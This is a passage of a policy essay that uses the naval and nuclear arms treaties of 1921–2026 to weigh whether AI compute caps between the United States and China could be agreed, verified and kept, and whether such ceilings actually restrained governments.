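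Gan's results are less encouraging for equal ceilings. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement could not start at the original monitoring cost. Halving that cost would reduce the necessary response time to about 3.4 months, which would be short enough at first. Equal ceilings may be politically easier to accept, but they would need cheaper or better monitoring.

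### What a permanent cap could mean

A permanent treaty might have no end date. The ABM Treaty had none and lasted twice as long as New START, but either party could leave with six months' notice. The INF Treaty, which banned intermediate-range missiles, was also open-ended. It lasted 31 years, until the United States withdrew in 2019 over a missile it accused Russia of deploying. An open-ended treaty can't lapse because one government does nothing, but it still depends on each party wanting to stay.

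Negotiators could go further and leave out any right to withdraw. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets the general rules for this. Finke quotes three of its articles:

- Under Article 54, a treaty can end, or a party can leave, in the way the treaty provides or at any time if all the parties consent.
- Under Article 56, a party cannot leave a treaty without an exit clause unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave.
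- Under Article 62, a party can invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee it, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do.

A permanent AI cap could therefore state that no party may withdraw, which would remove most of the doubt under Article 56. A country could still argue for release under Article 62. Finke suggests that the most likely case would be an outsider gaining a realistic chance to develop more advanced AI than the parties had. But negotiators already expect both this danger and better algorithms, so a party would find it hard to claim that either was unforeseen.

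International judges have also read Article 62 narrowly. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's argument that political change, poorer economic prospects and new environmental knowledge justified ending a treaty with Slovakia on dams along the Danube. A country that wanted to leave an AI cap might do better to accuse another party of a serious violation, since Article 60 can let the others suspend or end a treaty in response.

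International law determines whether a country may lawfully leave a treaty, but it can't physically stop the country from leaving. The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, although it accepts many of its rules as customary law. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later, and many governments still dispute whether the withdrawal was valid. Germany's 1935 naval agreement with Britain was called "permanent" and had no exit clause, but Germany renounced it in 1939.

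An agreement could also make the obligation to cap AI permanent while letting the limit itself change. A fixed limit on training compute would restrict AI capabilities less as algorithms improved, so the parties would need a permanent way to revise it. If each party could veto revisions, the cap could remain legally in force long after it had stopped restricting anyone.

The NPT offers a more cautious way to make an AI cap permanent. It began with a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its parties decided to extend it indefinitely. By then they knew how inspections worked and which countries had joined. An AI agreement could likewise start with a fixed term, and governments could decide whether to make it permanent after they had experience with it.

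## Whether the ceilings restrained the parties

The governments that signed these treaties may have agreed only to ceilings they would have stayed under anyway. Anyone who cites the treaties as models assumes that the ceilings changed what governments did. Comparing the forces governments had planned with the ones they ended up with helps test that assumption.

### Planned and finished battleships

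Hughes asked the three largest navies to give up 70 capital ships: 30 American, 23 British and 17 Japanese. His proposal, printed as a US Senate document in 1921, lists new and old ships separately.

| | New ships | Tons when finished | Old ships | Tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 618,000 | 15 | 227,740 |
| British Empire | 4 | 172,000 | 19 | 411,375 |
| Japan | 7 | 289,100 | 10 | 159,828 |
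| Total | 26 | 1,079,100 | 44 | 798,943 |

Maurer and Maurer give the more common total of 66, which seems to leave out the four new British ships.

The 44 old ships are weak evidence of restraint, because navies retire old ships anyway and Hughes noted that Britain had already scrapped some of its 19. Of the new ships, yards had not started the four British ones or two of the Japanese ones. That left 20 under construction, 15 American and five Japanese. The two navies finished three as battleships, turned four into aircraft carriers and never completed the other 13.

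At most, the treaty kept 17 unfinished ships out of the American and Japanese battle fleets and prevented whatever ships Britain and Japan would have started next. Some of the American ships were more than 60 percent complete.

### Whether governments had already decided

Costlow, a former Pentagon official, argues that arms control usually ratifies decisions that governments have already made. In 1919 Britain told its armed forces to plan for no great war for ten years. In Japan, Kato Tomosaburo said after the American invitation to the Washington Conference arrived that there was "no chance" of building his fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, and that he wanted to scrap the plan. John Maurer, in The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, explains this by the rise in Japan's naval budget from about ¥85 million in 1915 to ¥484 million in 1921, when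 it took almost a third of national spending.

The American Congress was also cutting back. Jon Hoffman, a Marine Corps major who taught history at the US Naval Academy, points out that Congress rejected Woodrow Wilson's 1919 programme, slowed the one it had approved in 1916 and would not pay for enough sailors to man the existing fleet. By his account, naval spending after the treaty fell to a sixth of its 1918 level and stayed close to that until 1934. That comparison exaggerates the treaty's effect, because 1918 was a war year and spending would have dropped sharply anyway.

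Another analyst, Bruce Berkowitz, concluded that the Washington treaty may have been "irrelevant". Maurer disputes this in his chapter of the Goldstein and Maurer collection, and his best evidence comes from Britain. At the end of the First World War, Britain cancelled three battlecruisers in the hope that the United States would slow down too, but the Americans kept building. By the winter of 1920–21, the British government had reluctantly decided to match American and Japanese construction if it couldn't get an agreement. Winston Churchill wanted to announce a programme of about four capital ships a year for four or five years.

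An agreement was far from certain. Prime Minister David Lloyd George had sought naval limits twice in 1919 without success, and he stayed away from Washington partly because he expected another failure. Global Maritime History's *Creating Foundations for Diplomacy* cites a telegram in which the Foreign Secretary, Lord Curzon, feared that Britain would be drawn into an arms race if the conference failed. President Harding felt "very strongly" about finishing the six American battlecruisers, according to Senator Henry Cabot Lodge. If the other powers had turned him down, he could have made a much better case to Congress for funding them.

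Costlow is right that all three governments wanted to spend less. But Britain's experience shows that this wasn't enough to stop them building, since each was prepared to build if the others did. The treaty let them stop together. It probably made the most difference to the ships already under construction and to Britain's plans, and the least to the eight further ships that Japan had planned but not begun.

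### Ships the treaty did not limit

Another test is what governments did where they were free to build. The Washington treaty set no limit on the number of cruisers. By 1927, according to Hoffman, Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers finished or under construction, and the United States had 155,000. Congress also provided almost no money to fortify Hawaii, although the treaty allowed fortifications there.

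The United States did not use its full carrier quota either. It was allowed 54,000 tons more than Japan, but in 1936 it was more than 50,000 tons below its limit, while Japan had nearly reached its own. The American advantage had therefore almost disappeared. American restraint came mainly from Congress and only partly from the treaty.

Japan, by contrast, built energetically where the treaties allowed, but completed no new battleships during the building holiday. It began Yamato soon after the limits ended, and Britain started two battleships on the first day it could. Both governments had evidently wanted ships that the treaties kept them from building. The ceilings seem to have restrained Japan more than the United States, although American nationalists complained about them too.

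### Whether the limits led to war

Costlow and Maurer also blame the treaties for helping to bring about the attack on Pearl Harbor. Their argument has four steps:

1. Naval limits encouraged the United States and Britain to expect further cuts, so they built less than the treaties allowed.
2. They rearmed too slowly after Japan gave notice in 1934, partly because they hoped to bring it back to the table.
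3. Japan gained a temporary advantage.
4. Japan attacked while the advantage lasted.

The last two steps have good support. A Japanese government paper of September 1941, which Costlow quotes, warned that American naval power would overtake Japan's after the following autumn. It concluded that Japan would eventually have to surrender without a fight.

The first step, that the treaties held back American shipbuilding, is much weaker. Congress had begun cutting the navy before the conference met, and the Depression gave it another reason to. President Herbert Hoover requested no new ships. Costlow cites evidence that lawmakers also hesitated to pay for ships that a later treaty might scrap. That seems plausible, but it is hard to believe they would otherwise have paid for a large fleet.

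The treaty only slightly reduced American strength relative to Japan's. Hoffman estimates that without it, Japan would have had 55 percent of American capital ship strength instead of 60 percent. The estimate assumes the United States would have finished its ships, which was doubtful.

Maurer and Maurer write that President Franklin Roosevelt kept trying to win Japan back through American restraint after it walked out of the London conference. If he aimed to deter an attack, this was a serious mistake, but he made it after Japan had rejected the limits. Hoffman replies that rearmament began in 1934, and that by 1939 the United States had more ships under construction than Japan.

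The paper of September 1941 also shows that Japan's advantage was about to end because the United States was rearming. Other pressures were pushing Japan towards war, including its long campaign in China and the loss of American oil that summer. The ceilings had expired almost five years earlier. They may have affected when Japan attacked, but the case that they caused the war is weak.

### The value of knowing what a rival can build

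A ceiling can be useful even if it only confirms what a government was going to do anyway, because its rivals can't be sure in advance what that will be. In 1921 a Japanese planner could not know whether Congress would pay to finish the American ships under construction. Before retiring any old ships, the United States would have about 728,000 tons of capital ships if Congress stopped work on all of them and 1,346,000 if it finished them all. Under the treaty, the planner could expect about 525,000 tons until at least the end of 1936.

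Cautious governments that have to guess how many ships a rival will build prepare for the higher figure. Admiral John Jellicoe, sent to survey Britain's imperial defences in 1919, recommended keeping 16 capital ships in the Pacific to balance Japan, at a running cost of £14 million a year. Once Japan had accepted a limit of nine full-size replacements, a fleet that large was harder to justify. So even if Berkowitz was right about what each government would have built without the treaty, the treaty spared the others from guessing.

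This benefit lasts only while governments believe the limit will hold. Takahashi Korekiyo, Japan's prime minister when the treaty was signed, told parliament that the treaty would let Japan cut military spending. As finance minister in the 1930s, he said he would go on resisting naval increases even if Japan left the treaties. Rebel soldiers murdered him in February 1936. The limits had helped politicians like Takahashi control the navy, but couldn't protect them from violent opponents at home.

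### Nuclear cuts and the end of the Cold War

The nuclear reductions look larger than the naval ones. Each side had more than 10,000 strategic warheads before START, and New START allowed 1,550, a fall of about 85 percent, though the later figure undercounted bomber weapons. Much of this decline fits Costlow's view. The American and Russian presidents had announced the Moscow Treaty's cuts before negotiating it, and the United States was already close to New START's ceiling when that treaty was announced.

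Costlow also points to the INF Treaty of 1987, which was signed after Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in Moscow, although the Reagan administration's approach had hardly changed since 1983. Some large cuts needed no treaty. In autumn 1991, President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, and neither asked for inspections.

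Those informal promises also lacked the ceiling on short-range weapons and the right to check compliance that a treaty can add. American officials later said that Russia was expanding its stockpile, and they could only estimate its size.

START II is a useful comparison because its ban on land-based missiles with several warheads never took effect. The United States later reduced its land-based missiles to one warhead each anyway, while Russia kept several warheads on many of its missiles and developed new ones to carry them. A binding ban would have changed little for the United States, which had come to prefer single warheads, but it would have required Russia to give up weapons it wanted. A ceiling's effect on a party depends on whether that party wants to exceed it, so an average across all parties can hide a large effect on one of them.

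New START did not stop relations from deteriorating, and Russia seized Crimea four years after signing it. Costlow cites this as evidence that arms control doesn't make rivals friendlier, and he is right. But the same events count against his claim that treaties mainly reflect the politics of the moment. The ceilings stayed in force for twelve more years, through the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and American officials found at most a small Russian excess. The United States could have put hundreds of spare warheads back on its missiles. Neither side may have much wanted a larger force, but keeping the limits was easier than negotiating them again would have been.

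The expiry of New START in February 2026 could eventually provide a better test. The ceiling probably restrained both countries if they quickly add warheads now that it is gone, and probably did little if they stay near 1,550 deployed warheads for years without a treaty. Ten months after the expiry, it is too early to tell, and there is no official warhead count.

Some accounts also credit arms control with helping to end the Cold War, but the order of events gives this limited support. Gorbachev took power in 1985, two years before the INF Treaty, and START I was not signed until July 1991, well after the Berlin Wall had opened. The INF Treaty may have strengthened Gorbachev's argument that the West was less of a threat, but the treaties were more a result of political change in Moscow than a cause of it. Their firmer achievement came after the Soviet Union broke up. START I took effect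 three years later and bound Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine to reductions that the Soviet government had accepted.

### The dispute over AI arms control in 2026

People have drawn very different lessons from the Washington conference, and AI has now revived the argument. In the foreword to the Goldstein and Maurer collection, Ernest May writes that commentators in the 1920s admired the conference's boldness. By the late 1930s many saw it as wishful thinking, and early in the Cold War sceptics cited it to show that nuclear agreements needed strict enforcement.

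Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect China to support limits for two reasons. China is behind in advanced models and chips, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down. It could also cheat, because the Communist Party can ignore a treaty at home while American companies would have to obey the law. Dodge and Hochberg compare such cheating with German violations of the Versailles treaty and Soviet violations during the Cold War.

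They also call it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that governments can count and cap. The same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any change in the inventory an inspector would see. (They say Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section that makes this argument.) They want the United States to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and expertise rather than negotiate. They cite estimates that Western control over these inputs could last another five to ten years.

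The warning about cheating matters more for AI than it did for battleships. The known excess tonnage on oversized warships added up to little more than the weight of one battleship, whereas a hidden cluster might be enough to train a dangerous model. But Versailles is a poor comparison, because the victors imposed it on Germany.

Dodge and Hochberg's alternative, export controls, depends on much of the same information as a cap. To deny China chips, the United States has to know where chips go, and Dodge and Hochberg describe how badly this tracking works. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted chips, and at least eleven Chinese organizations sought access to such chips through cloud services. If governments can improve tracking enough to enforce export controls, they can also use it to help check a ceiling. Export controls do have the advantage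 of not requiring anyone to trust Chinese declarations.

A time limit on American control could also be a reason to negotiate soon. Maurer and Maurer think fear of American shipyards made Britain and Japan willing to negotiate. They want the United States to rearm, including in AI, but hope this will lead to agreements later. If Western control of chips lasts only five to ten years, the United States will probably never have a stronger bargaining position than it has now.

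Other writers think checks on AI are feasible. Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that governments can constrain how companies develop and release frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. This counters the claim that AI can't be inspected, but rules on how a company develops its models wouldn't necessarily limit how much computing power it has. Gordon Goldstein (2026), writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, describes Anthropic's appeal to its rivals as a call for arms control that may be imperative but will be difficult to achieve.

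Costlow's view implies that capping AI power will be very difficult. In 1921 all three naval powers wanted to spend less, and their negotiators needed less than three months. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a proposal to ban superintelligence, points out that START took nine years of intermittent talks. The United States and China are both still trying to build more AI, so there is no decision to limit it that a treaty could ratify. On this reading, advocates of a cap should first try to persuade the two governments that they would be better off with less AI, and work out the numbers afterwards.

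The same difference makes the warning about complacency less convincing for AI. Congress neglected the navy in the 1920s because voters did not want to pay for it. American companies are buying chips as fast as they can, and a ceiling high enough for them to accept would hardly make them lose interest. A low ceiling could still do lasting harm if the companies dismissed researchers or sold chips while China secretly kept building.

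Daley suggests a smaller bargain based on predictability. The United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let a joint technical body monitor them, but neither would have to stop training. Each would be less likely to be surprised into an expensive emergency response. Daley admits that this makes sense only if neither country expects a short lead to become permanent. A country in the lead that did expect this would have no reason to warn its rival, even with better inspections.

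Three specialists from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies want to start arms control before dangerous uses of AI become normal. Their article, *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Arms Control Today, 2026), describes an April 2026 conference of AI companies, governments and security experts. The conference takes its name from the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, California, where biologists discussed the risks of genetic engineering. The organizers want shared standards and thresholds for AI that could help someone make or use nuclear or biological weapons. Several leading AI companies and a number of states have endorsed the effort, and a second conference is due in April 2027.

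These standards would restrict particular dangers without capping anyone's total AI power. They might be easier to agree on because no country would have to accept a smaller share. Acting early also avoids the problem Hughes faced in 1921, when governments had to abandon ships they had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on.

But governments have rarely limited weapons that nobody yet has. *Controlling Tomorrow* (2019) attributes this to secrecy. A country that leads in a new technology hides its work to prevent copying, which also makes it hard for rivals to judge who is ahead. By the time the leader learns that others are catching up, the technology has usually begun to emerge. AI companies publish some of their models and test results, so their progress is easier to follow than that of most weapons programmes. However, the leading laboratories also have stronger models that they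 haven't released, and a limit agreed in advance would most need to cover those.
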